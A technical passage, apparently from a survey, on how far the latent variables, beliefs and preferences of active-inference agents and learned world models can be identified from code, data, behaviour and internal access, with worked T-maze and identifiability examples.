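Researchers can read the coarse variables of such an agent directly because the procedure stores them explicitly. This does not help recover variables from a network that learned its own internal code. Zaghw and colleagues tested their translation and found that it reproduced the original program. They leave a formal treatment of the link to the renormalisation group for future work.

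Nuijten and de Vries's pendulum agent would be a good first test case for blanket detection. Its inputs and outputs already mark its outer boundary, so a researcher would search for subsystems within the network. The researcher could then compare the recovered variables with the pendulum's true angle and speed, and check whether those variables predict the agent's behaviour in new episodes better than an equally short summary made without blankets.

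## Variables designers write into agents and variables agents learn

A researcher who studies a flame has to discover its macrovariables, but an engineer can write some into an agent, such as a variable called "location of the cheese". Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023), in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*, argue that this makes active-inference agents unusually transparent. They say that committing to a generative model "dissolves the explainability problem" because anyone can look up what the agent believes. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, similarly say that "every internal variable has a defined probabilistic role", so an observer can trace an action back to the preferences and beliefs behind it.

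This is plausible for agents whose variables a designer defined by hand. It becomes less so as training supplies more of them.

### An agent made of tables

The simplest active-inference agents store their generative model as tables of probabilities. The tables give the likelihood of each observation in each hidden state, the transitions between states under each action, the preferred observations and the initial beliefs. Some agents also have a table of habits.

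Wilson and colleagues demonstrate such an agent in a T-maze. One arm contains cheese and the other gives a shock. Both arrangements are equally likely, and a cue elsewhere in the maze shows which arm has the cheese. The agent can't leave an arm once it has entered. It looks only one step ahead, so it can't plan to use information from the cue.

Entering either arm takes the agent to state 1, where the likelihood table gives cheese or a shock with equal probability. Visiting the cue takes it to state 2 or state 3, also with equal probability. State 2 always produces the signal "left" and state 3 the signal "right". Suppose the preferred probabilities are 0.64 for cheese, 0.04 for a shock and 0.16 for each signal. The scores for the first move are then:

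| Action | Predicted observations | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter either arm | Cheese or shock, 0.5 each | 1.14 | 0.69 | 1.83 |
| Visit the cue | "Left" or "right", 0.5 each | 1.14 | 0 | 1.14 |

The agent chooses the action with the lowest score, so it checks the cue. These preferences make the risk equal, so the whole difference comes from ambiguity, which the agent computes from the likelihood table. An experimenter can confirm this by editing the table so that states 2 and 3 each produce either signal half the time. The cue's score then rises to 1.83, and the agent no longer has a reason to go there. In the unedited maze, once the agent sees the "right" signal, the right arm scores 0.45 and the left arm 3.22, so the agent goes to the cheese.

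The preferences matter too. If they were 0.88 for cheese and 0.04 for each other outcome, an arm would score 1.67 and the cue 2.53, and the agent would gamble on an arm.

This explains the choice well, but the explanation depends on how the designer divided the world into states. *Understanding, Explanation, and Active Inference* (Parr and Pezzulo, 2021) describes a T-maze agent with a hidden state for which arm is more likely to hold the reward. With the original preferences, and arms that match this hidden state 90% of the time, an arm would score 1.46 and the cue 1.14. With perfectly reliable arms, every option would score 1.14, because entering an arm would reveal as much as the cue does. Both designs predict the same observations for the first move, but their scores explain the move differently, and when the scores are tied they don't explain it at all.

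Wilson and colleagues met a similar problem when they measured empowerment, which is roughly how many distinguishable outcomes an agent can choose between. In their maze, empowerment is 1 bit at the start, 0 in an arm and about 1.58 bits after the cue. In a standard software version of the maze, which also records the agent's position as an observation, empowerment is at its maximum before the first move. They designed their smaller maze partly for this reason.

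Parr and Pezzulo's agent also answers questions about its moves. When asked why it went to the cue, it replies that it did not know where the reward was, so it explored. That is correct, but the designers wrote the link between the move and the reason into the model, which predicts the words "did not know" and "explored" whenever the first move is to the cue. An agent that went there out of habit would presumably give the same answer. When Parr and Pezzulo questioned an agent that had never moved through the maze, it answered that it had not known where the reward was but had gone straight to it. After hearing its own answer, it changed that answer to a wrong guess.

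Albarracin and colleagues propose a self-report system of this kind, perhaps using a large language model to put the agent's beliefs into words, but they report no experiment. An auditor would do better to read the agent's tables than to rely on its self-reports.

### Objects and motions in AXIOM

*AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learns simple video games from pixels without a neural network. The agent uses four mixture models, which treat each piece of data as coming from one of several components.

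In a game where a ball bounces off a paddle, the slot model assigns each of the image's 33,600 pixels to a "slot", a short list of numbers for the position, colour and size of one object. The identity model sorts slots into types, such as ball and paddle, by their colour and shape. The transition model holds a library of motions, such as falling or moving left, each of which is a linear rule for an object's next state. The recurrent model represents interactions. It uses an object's state and type, the nearest object and the agent's action to predict the reward and the object's next motion.

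| Model | Fixed by the designers | Discovered during play |
|---|---|---|
| Slot | Which numbers mean position, colour and size | How many objects there are, and their values |
| Identity | That type depends on colour and shape | The types |
| Transition | That each motion is linear, and how noisy it is | The motions, which all objects share |
| Recurrent | The list of features to consider | Which features go with which motions and rewards |

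As the agent plays, it adds a component to a model whenever none of that model's existing components explains a new observation well enough, up to a fixed limit. Every 500 frames it also tries merging pairs of components in the recurrent model. For example, the agent might have separate components for several times the ball hit the bottom of the screen and the agent lost points. Merging them produces a general rule that also covers places where the ball has not yet landed.

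Heins and colleagues created ten games and gave each agent 10,000 steps to learn each one. AXIOM outscored two strong reinforcement-learning systems, BBF and DreamerV3, on average in six games. In Hunt it scored 206, against 4 and 6 for the other two. It tied with the better rival in two games and came last in Cross and Drive, although the paper describes its scores as higher or on par in every game. That description is too generous for Drive, where AXIOM scored −49 and BBF −37, with a spread of about 5 points between runs. AXIOM used at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. This is impressive, but the team designed the games around single-coloured objects that move smoothly and interact rarely, which match the assumptions built into AXIOM.

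Designers can set a variable that an agent would otherwise learn. AXIOM, for example, normally learns how close two objects must be to interact. When the researchers instead set this distance by hand for each game, the average score rose in nine of the ten games.

AXIOM's position variable does represent position, because the designers fixed how it relates to the pixels. It is less certain what the "type" variable represents. Halfway through one game, the researchers changed either the shape or the colour of every object. The agent still recognised the types after the shape change, but after the colour change it created new types and had to relearn how they moved. In that game, "type" therefore meant something closer to "colour". Because the model is readable, the researchers could fix this by telling the agent to identify objects by shape alone, but they needed the experiment to learn what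 the variable tracked.

### A deep agent taken apart

Deep active-inference agents replace the tables with neural networks, and their latent variables are network activations. Champion, Grześ and colleagues built such an agent one part at a time in *Deconstructing deep active inference* to find out which parts work.

The first version was a variational autoencoder, and the next added a transition network that predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. These early versions moved at random, but they learned to reconstruct images and sequences of images. The full agent also had a critic, a network that estimates the expected free energy of each action. The agent's task was to move squares to the bottom-left corner of an image and ellipses and hearts to the bottom-right. It earned more reward the closer the shape was to the correct corner when it crossed the bottom edge,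 and lost a point if the shape had not crossed after 50 actions.

The agent failed under all three action-selection methods the researchers tried. They examined its actions to find out why and saw that it had learned to choose "down" almost every time. An otherwise identical agent that maximised reward solved the task, and with one of those methods it did better than three standard reinforcement-learning systems.

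The only difference between the two was a term called "epistemic value", which should make the agent seek information. In the code, this term measured the gap between the transition network's prediction and the encoder's estimate after the next image arrived. Because the agent minimised this gap, it preferred actions whose results it could already predict. By always choosing "down", it became very good at predicting what "down" does. When the researchers trained an agent on reward alone for 200,000 steps and then added 1% of this term, its reward fell sharply.

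An example shows why the term had the wrong effect. Suppose an agent gives two hidden states probabilities of 0.5 each, and an observation changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. The information gain is the divergence of the new belief from the old one, 0.37, and the usual formula subtracts it from the score. The deep agent's approximation reverses the divergence, which gives 0.51, and adds it. Since lower scores are better, the same observation makes an action look better under the usual formula but worse under the approximation.

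Someone who trusted the label would have said that the agent kept choosing "down" to gain information. The variational free energy fell smoothly during training in both the failed agent and the successful one, so monitoring it would not have exposed the failure.

These results concern one formula and one task, so they do not show that deep active inference can't work. An earlier agent by Fountas and colleagues solved the same task with a different formula. Champion and colleagues also found mismatches between theory and code in the earlier agents they reviewed. One agent's formula referred to hidden states, but its code had none.

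The agent could reconstruct the images, so its latent state must have contained the object's shape and position, but nobody had assigned either to a particular latent variable. Wilson and colleagues rightly say that explanations improve when each latent variable corresponds to one meaningful feature, but ordinary training does not guarantee that correspondence.

### World models that predict their own code

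A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns to predict a representation of the next observation instead of the observation itself. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a predictor estimates the next embedding from the current one and an action. Prediction would be trivial if the encoder gave every image the same embedding, so engineers add a loss term that keeps the embeddings spread out.

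Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026), in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*, prove that under certain assumptions this loss is a variational free energy. They match the parts as follows:

| In the JEPA | In active inference |
|---|---|
| Embedding | Hidden state |
| Prediction error | Complexity |
| Term that spreads out the embeddings | Information that states carry about observations |
| Distance to the goal's embedding | Preference |
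| Disagreement among several predictors | Information gain about the model's parameters |
| Nothing | Information gain about hidden states |

Whether the match holds depends on how engineers spread out the embeddings. VICReg uses only their variances and correlations, so it gives the same score to points spread evenly through a cube as to a Gaussian with the same variances, although the cube has about 0.18 nats less entropy per dimension. It can therefore overestimate how informative the embeddings are, and the loss may no longer be an upper bound on surprise. SIGReg pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, which removes the overestimate if it succeeds completely.

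The proof also assumes that the encoder adds a little random noise. Real JEPAs add none, and Arnez and Gomez-Villa call the noise "an interpretive device". They report no experiments but list five predictions. One is that SIGReg produces embeddings equally spread in all directions, which nearly restates what SIGReg does. The other four compare SIGReg with VICReg, so testing them would not show whether an embedding works as a belief.

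According to a related theorem, training under suitable conditions recovers the world's variables only up to a rotation. Distances between embeddings would then be meaningful, even though individual coordinates would not. The theorem applies to embeddings with as many dimensions as the world has variables, but the JEPA that best fits the theory has 192 dimensions, far more than are needed to describe its world.

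The last row of the table may be the most informative. According to Arnez and Gomez-Villa, no current JEPA world model computes how much information a plan would give about hidden states, and under their assumptions ambiguity is the same for every plan. The T-maze agent went to the cue because of these two quantities. A JEPA planner would need another reason to go there, such as disagreement among its predictors, which would fade once they had all learned the maze.

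### Several scores with one name

Researchers use "expected free energy" for several different functions, so saying that an agent minimises it is not a precise explanation. Champion, Bowman and colleagues compare four in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*. Risk plus ambiguity, the version in the T-maze table, always equals a formula based on information gain and preference, as *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) also proves. The T-maze agent therefore behaves the same way whether an observer describes it as avoiding ambiguity or seeking information.

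The other two formulas use preferences over hidden states instead of observations. They equal each other, but they can give a higher score than the first pair. Champion and colleagues leave open whether this changes behaviour. A simple example shows that it can. Suppose a robot has two charging docks that both show a green light, and a corridor with a red one. It assigns preferred probabilities of 0.8 to dock A, 0.1 to dock B and 0.1 to the corridor, which amount to 0.9 for green and 0.1 for red. One plan certainly reaches dock B. The other reaches dock A half the time and the corridor otherwise. Ambiguity is zero throughout, so only risk matters:

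| Plan | Risk over observations | Risk over hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Dock B for certain | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| Dock A or the corridor | 0.51 | 0.57 |

An agent that uses observations goes to dock B, and one that uses hidden states takes the gamble.

Sometimes a designer can't translate preferences over observations into preferences over states. In Champion and colleagues' example, one state produces the first of two observations 60% of the time and the other produces it 40%. To prefer that observation with probability 0.8, the agent would need state preferences of 2 and −1, which aren't probabilities. The T-maze has the same problem, because state 1 produces cheese and shocks equally often, so no preference over the three states can favour cheese over shocks.

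Other researchers have changed the formula itself. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, look for a formula that does extend variational free energy into the future. Their first candidate, the "free energy of the future", does not reward information. They then propose the "free energy of the expected future", which has an explicit term for information gain. Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference*, used this version in a deep agent. With the original T-maze tables, the three formulas give these scores:

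| Formula | Enter an arm | Visit the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Expected free energy | 1.83 | 1.14 |
| Free energy of the future | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| Free energy of the expected future | 1.14 | 1.14 |

The agent has a reason to check the cue only under the first formula. The third formula includes an information gain of 0.69 for the cue, but its preference term penalises the cue by 0.69 more than it penalises an arm, so the two cancel. This always happens when the agent's beliefs are exact, and only the risk remains. *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* reaches the same remainder by a different derivation. The code can therefore contain a term called "information gain", with the right value, that has no net effect on the choice.

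Mazzaglia and colleagues take the more relaxed view that "the imperative of the functional stays the same" in the different versions. This is a fair summary of what designers hope for, since they generally want agents to pursue preferred outcomes and reduce uncertainty, but it doesn't help explain why a particular agent took a particular action, such as turning left.

Removing the information term has also had mixed effects. Champion and colleagues' deep agent, which had been failing, worked once the term was removed. Without it, AXIOM's average score rose in eight of ten games, though often by less than the variation between runs, and fell clearly in Bounce. Heins and colleagues explain that the term can draw the agent towards informative but low-reward states. However, the sign in their printed formula would make the agent avoid information, so their explanation makes sense only if the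 code uses the opposite sign.

### When a label is evidence

A designer's label is strong evidence when the code fixes both how a variable gets its value and how the agent uses it, as it does for the T-maze likelihood table. A label based on a training objective is weaker evidence, because a network can often reduce its loss without using the variable as the designer intended.

In 2018, Kai Ueltzhöffer described a deep agent that falls between these cases. It drives a simulated car up a hill, and the designer reserved the first coordinate of its latent state for the car's position. According to Champion and colleagues' review, the code replaces the encoder's estimate of that coordinate with the observed position, and the transition network's prediction of it with the target position. The label "position" therefore correctly describes the source of the value.

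The agent may not use this coordinate to steer the car. The encoder also receives the position as an input and could copy it into other coordinates, and the network that chooses actions reads all of them. A researcher could test this by changing only the first coordinate and checking whether the agent drives as if the car were somewhere else. If its driving did not change, the position it uses to steer would be stored in coordinates that nobody had labelled.

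## How far data and behaviour determine an agent's latent variables

Ueltzhöffer's car agent could represent the position it uses for steering in unlabelled coordinates, because training rewards a network for fitting its data, and many internal codes can fit the same data equally well.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution over the evidence. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, use a looser definition that suits latent variables better:

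p_θ(o) = p_θ′(o) for every observation o ⟹ θ ~ θ′

Here θ is a complete setting of the generative model, including its decoder and the distribution of its latent variables. The symbol ~ means that two settings differ only by changes from a stated list, such as measuring a distance in feet instead of metres. Calling a latent variable identifiable means little without specifying that list.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give a simple example of an unidentifiable model. A program draws a hidden number from a Gaussian distribution and prints "heads" if the number is positive. It prints heads 84% of the time whether the mean and standard deviation are both 1 or both 2. Identifiability is a property of the model, so neither more data nor a better fitting method can distinguish the two cases. Hyvärinen and colleagues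 say it seems futile to interpret the quantities in an unidentifiable model. That is slightly too strong, because the data do determine the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation, which can be interpreted.

### Rotations and relabellings

Suppose an agent's latent state z has two coordinates, the position of a cart and the brightness of the room. Each has a standard Gaussian distribution, and they are independent. A decoder g turns z into an image, and a matrix A predicts the next state:

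z(t+1) = A z(t) + noise

Suppose we rotate the latent space with a matrix R, so that z′ = Rz. The new decoder undoes the rotation before it generates the image, g′(z′) = g(R⁻¹z′), and the new transition matrix is A′ = RAR⁻¹. If we also rotate the noise, every sequence of images has exactly the same probability as before, so we cannot use the data to choose between the two versions.

If A has rows (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.5), position depends only on earlier position, and brightness only on earlier brightness. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives A′, with rows (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7), and each coordinate now seems to influence the other. A causal diagram drawn from A would therefore differ from one drawn from A′. The rotation preserves lengths, distances and the agent's predictions, so a variable defined by the predictions it supports can avoid this ambiguity.

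Data and behaviour constrain the latent states more tightly in agents that use probability tables, such as those in Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), *Prior preferences in active inference agents*. Mixing these states as a rotation does would usually produce negative "probabilities", so the main remaining freedom is to permute the labels. In the T-maze, swapping the names of states 2 and 3 in every table changes nothing the agent predicts or does. Three states allow six labellings and ten allow more than three million, but relabelling is harmless because the likelihood table still shows which state produces the signal "left". A designer who allows an extra state can also split the "left" state into two identical copies, so a good fit does not determine the number of states.

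The training objective can reduce the freedom to rotate the latent coordinates. The encoder in a variational autoencoder usually outputs a mean and a variance for each coordinate but no correlations between coordinates. Suppose that, for some image, the true posterior has variances of 0.1 and 0.5 and no correlation. The encoder can represent this posterior exactly. After the 45-degree rotation, the same posterior has a correlation of −0.67, which the encoder cannot represent, and its best approximation gives a variational free energy 0.29 nats higher. Training would therefore favour the original axes.

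This breaks the symmetry only partly. If the two variances are equal, the rotation carries no penalty, and swapping the coordinates or reversing their signs never does. The favoured axes are also the ones along which the uncertainty that remains after seeing an image is uncorrelated. If a near, dim cart tends to look like a far, bright one in the images, those axes will not be position and brightness.

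### Why independence is not enough

An obvious remedy is to require the latent variables to be independent, which works if they are not Gaussian and the decoder is linear. For example, two independent uniform variables fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond, in which an extreme value of one coordinate forces the other to the middle of its range, so the rotated coordinates are not independent. Linear independent component analysis (ICA) uses this loss of independence to recover the original variables up to their order, sign and scale.

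Independence alone does not identify the latent variables when the decoder can be any nonlinear function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that the problem then always has infinitely many solutions, and they published a fuller treatment in 1999. For example, suppose we replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. The percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so it is independent of height, and the two numbers together recover the weight. "Height and relative weight" is therefore a valid pair of independent components, and by the same argument so is "weight and relative height". *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that independence alone would let us treat any observed variable as one of the hidden components.

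*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) applies the point to neural networks designed to give each real factor, such as an object's colour or position, its own coordinate. It proves that for two or more independent latent variables, whatever their probability density, infinitely many transformations make every new variable depend on every old one while keeping the joint distribution the same. Adjusting the decoder to match leaves the data unchanged. A method that perfectly separates one set of variables therefore completely mixes the other, and no one can tell from the observations which set contains the real factors.

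The theorem covers arbitrary generative models, so real images might still have enough structure for some method to exploit. To test this, the researchers trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six strengths of regularisation and 50 random seeds on each of seven datasets. The seed and the strength of regularisation affected the results more than the choice of method did. The researchers found no way to identify the well-separated models without the true labels. All the encoders output a separate mean and variance for each latent variable, but the partial preference for certain axes that this creates was not enough to make the results reliable.

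Locatello and colleagues' result suggests that we can't infer an agent's latent variables from its training objective alone. But they considered isolated observations, and an agent also has a history and a record of its own actions.

### What time and context add

Data over time would resolve the ambiguity in the cart example. In the original coordinates, the next brightness is independent of the present position. In the rotated ones, each coordinate has a correlation of 0.2 with the next value of the other. So a modeller who requires the variables to be independent across time as well as at each moment can rule out the rotation. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that time series help because each additional time lag adds a constraint. The constraint rules out the rotation here only because the two variables persist at different rates, 0.9 and 0.5. If both had persisted at 0.9, A would have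 been the same after any rotation.

Khemakhem and colleagues use a more general source of constraints, an observed variable u that changes the distribution of the latent variables. It could be a label, a time index or earlier observations. Their main assumptions are:

- Given u, the latent variables are independent, and their distributions belong to a broad group called exponential families.
- Different latent states never give the same observation, apart from noise.
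- The data contain enough sufficiently different values of u. For five Gaussian latents whose means and variances both change, at least 11 are needed.

Under these conditions and some smoothness assumptions, the data determine the latent variables up to their order and a separate transformation of each one. In simulations with five latents and 40 contexts, the new method's estimates had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true values. An ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants designed to separate factors all failed to recover the latents.

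However, if the latents are Gaussian and u changes only their means, the rotation ambiguity returns. A world model falls under this exception when its transition network predicts a changing mean with a fixed spread and earlier observations and actions serve as u. The second assumption is also demanding, because a closed cupboard looks the same with or without a cup inside. The guarantee for training assumes unlimited data and an encoder that can represent the true posterior. Khemakhem and colleagues extended the result to discrete observations, such as the signals in the T-maze, but later found an error in the proof and withdrew that claim.

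### World models that learn from actions

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) ask the same question about the world models that agents use for planning. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, they study a joint-embedding architecture trained with SIGReg. They assume that the world has independent Gaussian latents that all persist equally well from one moment to the next, and that the embedding has as many dimensions as the world has latents.

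Their proof depends on how strongly successive values of different functions of a latent are correlated. If the correlation is 0.9 for the latent itself, it is 0.81 for a quadratic function of it and 0.73 for a cubic one. Training favours embeddings that change little between steps, so any nonlinear distortion makes the loss worse. But every direction in the latent space has the same correlation of 0.9, so training can't rule out a rotation. They also prove that, among worlds with independent latents, unchanging statistics and additive noise, only Gaussian ones guarantee that the latents are recovered up to a rotation.

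A rotation is harmless for some purposes. A planner that compares distances makes the same choices in rotated coordinates, and a linear probe works equally well because researchers fit it to each network separately. But a probe fitted to one network and applied to another with a different rotation would measure a mixture of variables.

Klindt and colleagues tested the theory on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When the joint angles followed a Gaussian random process, a linear readout recovered 95% of their variance. They then used recordings of a trained controller moving the same arm towards goals. The angles accounted for at most half of the variance in the embedding, although in the best case a linear probe still recovered about 80% of each angle's variance. Someone who saw only the probe's result could easily think the network had learned the angles and little else. The recordings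 broke several of the theory's assumptions at once, so the experiment does not show which one mattered most.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, add actions to the theory. Their world follows

z(t+1) = A z(t) + B a(t) + noise

where a is the action. Under two conditions, training recovers z up to a rotation Q, and recovers the effects of state and action as QAQ⁻¹ and QB.

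One condition is that the share of variance the model can predict for the least predictable latent must exceed the square of that share for the most predictable one. The cart and the lights fail this condition. If we leave out actions, the model can predict 81% of the variance in position and 25% of the variance in brightness, and 0.25 is less than 0.81², which is about 0.66. The theorem then cannot rule out a code that loses some information about brightness to make room for a nonlinear function of position. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in the experiments the error changed smoothly as the worlds crossed the condition's boundary.

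The other condition is that the agent must sometimes take different actions in the same state. If A is 0.9, B is 1 and the agent always chooses a = −0.4z, the next state is 0.5z on average. A model with A = 0.7 and B = 0.5 makes the same prediction, because 0.7 − 0.2 is also 0.5. The two models' predictions differ only for actions the agent never takes in that state. For an action of +1 in state 1, the first model predicts an average next state of 1.9 and the second predicts 1.2.

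A little random exploration restores identifiability in principle, but the estimates can remain poor. If the exploration has a standard deviation of 0.1, a model's error for freely varied actions can be 100 times its error on the agent's usual behaviour. In simulations, models trained with little exploration predicted the usual behaviour accurately but produced poor plans. The theory assumes linear Gaussian dynamics and observations that reveal the whole state, so the exact factor may differ for a real robot.

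These two papers suggest that a skilled, consistent agent provides poor evidence about its world model. The better it becomes at a task, the less often it visits unusual states or tries unusual actions. Researchers who want to identify the latent variables should therefore also record the agent acting partly at random.

Other work identifies the latents more precisely by assuming more about the structure of the world. *World Action Verifier* (2026) adapts a theorem by Lachapelle and colleagues for worlds in which each variable depends on only a few others and each action affects only a few variables. If the pattern of dependence meets certain conditions, the latents are identifiable up to their order and a separate transformation of each. In the cart example, this assumption helps distinguish the original latents from the rotated ones, because the original transition matrix has two non-zero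 entries and the rotated one has four. The assumption is natural for a gripper and a camera that move separately, but less so for the joints of one arm, where moving the shoulder also moves the hand.

*CausalWAM* (2026) has a more modest goal. It acknowledges that matching all the observations and actions does not by itself identify the full latent state or a unique encoder. It examines when a researcher can separate the group of variables that the agent's choices depend on from the others, without fixing the coordinates within that group. This may be enough to explain behaviour. To explain why a robot stopped at an obstacle, for example, a researcher needs to find the variables that carry information about the obstacle, but can usually ignore those that represent the wallpaper.

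### Beliefs and preferences behind the same choice

Someone who sees only an agent's behaviour also has to separate what it believes from what it wants. Suppose one agent gives an action a 0.8 chance of success and values success at 1, while another gives it a 0.4 chance and values success at 2. If both value failure at 0, the action has an expected value of 0.8 for each. Both would prefer it to a guaranteed 0.7 and reject it for a guaranteed 0.9.

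The complete class theorem shows how general this problem is. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. By this theorem, every admissible rule is, under certain conditions, optimal for some prior beliefs. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) lists a convex loss function and a compact set of possible decisions among the conditions. The class consists of the rules that are optimal for some prior, and *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) explains "complete" to mean that for any rule outside the class, some rule inside it is better.

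The theorem starts from a given loss function, and a different loss function generally calls for a different prior. Imagine a robot that sounds a fire alarm whenever its sensor reading is more than nine times as likely with a fire as without one. A Bayesian designer would choose this threshold by multiplying the odds against a fire by the cost of a false alarm, then dividing by the cost of a missed fire. All three of these designs give nine:

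| Prior probability of fire | Cost of a missed fire, if a false alarm costs 1 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.50 | 1/9 | 9 |

An observer could watch the robot respond to every possible reading and still not know whether it assigns fires a high probability or a high cost. *What is value*, a paper on active inference, uses the theorem to argue that prior beliefs can replace cost functions without changing behaviour, and notes that the pair of beliefs and costs is "not necessarily unique".

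Two broader claims about active inference depend on results of this kind. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* uses the complete class theorem to argue that any network in a certain class implicitly performs active inference under some generative model. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) specify an agent by a model of what it predicts and a model of what it prefers. They conclude that any reinforcement-learning agent meeting their assumptions behaves like an active-inference agent with some pair of these models. Both claims establish that a suitable description of the network or agent exists. If many such descriptions exist, an agent's behaviour gives no reason to treat one of them as what the agent believes. Isomura and colleagues' dictionary does more than show that such a description exists, but only for one kind of network.

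Habits can also produce the same choices as calculating expected free energy. In the agents that Torresan and colleagues describe, the probability of a plan depends on a prior over plans, which active inference normally calculates from expected free energy (G). In the T-maze, G is 1.83 for each arm and 1.14 for the cue, so an agent that chooses among the three moves with probabilities proportional to e^(−G) visits the cue half the time and enters each arm a quarter of the time. An agent with a habit table of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 does the same on its first move without calculating G.

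### What varied environments can separate

Changing the environment can reveal the habit. If an experimenter makes the cue random and lets both agents learn that it is, only the agent with the table of habits still favours the cue.

Some changes don't help distinguish the three designs of the fire robot. Doubling the penalty for a false alarm raises the threshold from 9 to 18 in all three, and further evidence about fire multiplies the odds by the same factor in each.

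Bets are a better way to determine the robot's prior. Suppose a ticket gives the robot one unit of battery charge if there is a fire. If charge is equally valuable whether or not there is a fire, a robot with a prior of 0.10 should trade up to 0.10 units for the ticket, and one with a prior of 0.01 should trade only up to 0.01. A representation theorem in the tradition of the statistician Leonard Savage generalizes this result. According to *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018), if an agent's preferences over a full set of possible acts satisfy five axioms, they determine a unique set of beliefs. These preferences also determine its utilities, apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

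The bet depends on the assumption about the charge. If the robot with a prior of 0.01 values charge 11 times as much during a fire, it too will pay 0.10 for the ticket, and the two robots are again indistinguishable. A trained network may also violate the axioms, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case the theorem does not apply. No experimenter can offer an agent every possible act, so in practice behaviour narrows down the agent's beliefs and preferences but does not determine them uniquely.

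Preferences can also change what an agent believes. Torresan and colleagues compared four agents that learned to navigate a grid and differed only in their preferences. The agents with intermediate goals performed best but learned less about how actions change the world. A researcher who compared the agents by performance alone might wrongly conclude that the best performers had the most accurate beliefs.

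### What internal access adds

Someone who can read the fire robot's program can settle the question if it stores the prior and the two costs separately. But if it stores only the number 9, the robot has no separate belief about fires or dread of them, and closer inspection would not find any. An outside observer may therefore face ambiguity either because evidence is missing or because there are no separate variables to find, and only someone with internal access can tell which.

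In a trained network, the prior and the costs would be unlabelled, but an experimenter could look for them by intervening. Suppose some activation seems to encode the probability of fire. Changing it should change both the alarm threshold and the price the robot will pay for a ticket, whereas changing a cost should change only the threshold. If every intervention that changes the threshold also changes the price, or if the network cannot take bets, there is little reason to describe the prior and the costs as separate quantities.

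Internal access also removes the ambiguity about rotation for a single network, because researchers can see from the weights which coordinates that network uses. Those coordinates may still not be the natural ones, and the next training run may use different ones. Researchers must also still choose which functions of the activations to treat as variables, so they can explain the same computation in more than one way.

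| Evidence | What it can fix | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate observations | The distribution of the data | Almost everything about the latent variables, unless the form of the model is restricted |
| Sequences with varied contexts and actions | The latent variables up to a rotation, or up to order and separate rescaling under stronger assumptions; the effects of actions the agent has tried | Whether the assumptions hold; the effects of untried actions |
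| Choices in one setting | How the agent ranks its options there | How far beliefs, preferences or habits produce the ranking |
| Choices across many bets and environments | Beliefs, and preferences up to a zero point and unit, if the agent is consistent and values prizes equally in every state | Beliefs and preferences when those conditions fail; the internal code |
| Internal states, weights and interventions | The code this agent uses, and whether it stores beliefs and preferences separately | Which functions of the code to treat as variables; whether another agent uses the same code |

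## Belief states as macrovariables of trained networks

A researcher with full access to a network still has to choose which functions of its activations to treat as variables. Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, provides a rule for choosing. The rule groups together all histories that justify the same predictions about the future. It refers only to observable events, so rotating or relabelling a latent space doesn't change the groups.

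### Histories that predict the same future

Suppose a machine prints 0, then 1, then either 0 or 1 at random, and keeps repeating this cycle. A reader who starts in the middle and sees 01 can work out that the random digit comes next. A reader who sees 10 can't tell which of the two digits was the random one. Both should give 0 and 1 even odds for the next digit. But the first reader can be certain that the digit after that will be 0, while the second should give 0 a one-in-four chance.

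The histories 01 and 10 therefore belong to different groups, while 001 and 101 belong to the same one, because the random digit comes next in both cases. Each group is a causal state. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state if, for every possible future,

p(future | h) = p(future | h′)

Despite their name, causal states are defined by prediction, not by the effects of interventions. The definition discards everything about the past that makes no difference to the future. It also guarantees closure, because the present causal state and the next observation determine the next causal state.

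Someone who knows how a machine works can make the same predictions from a belief state, the probability distribution over its hidden states given everything observed so far. Suppose a machine is in hidden state A or B and stays in its present state with probability 0.9 at each step. It emits a signal with probability 0.8 in A and 0.3 in B. An observer who starts with even odds and sees the signal raises the probability of A to

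(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.727

The machine may then switch, so the probability of A at the next step is 0.9 × 0.727 + 0.1 × 0.273 = 0.682. If a second signal follows, the same calculation gives 0.781. If no signal follows, it gives 0.404. In general, for an observation x,

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities, and η′ is the new one. Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x while moving from one hidden state to another. **1** is a column of ones, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The observer can forget the history and keep only η.

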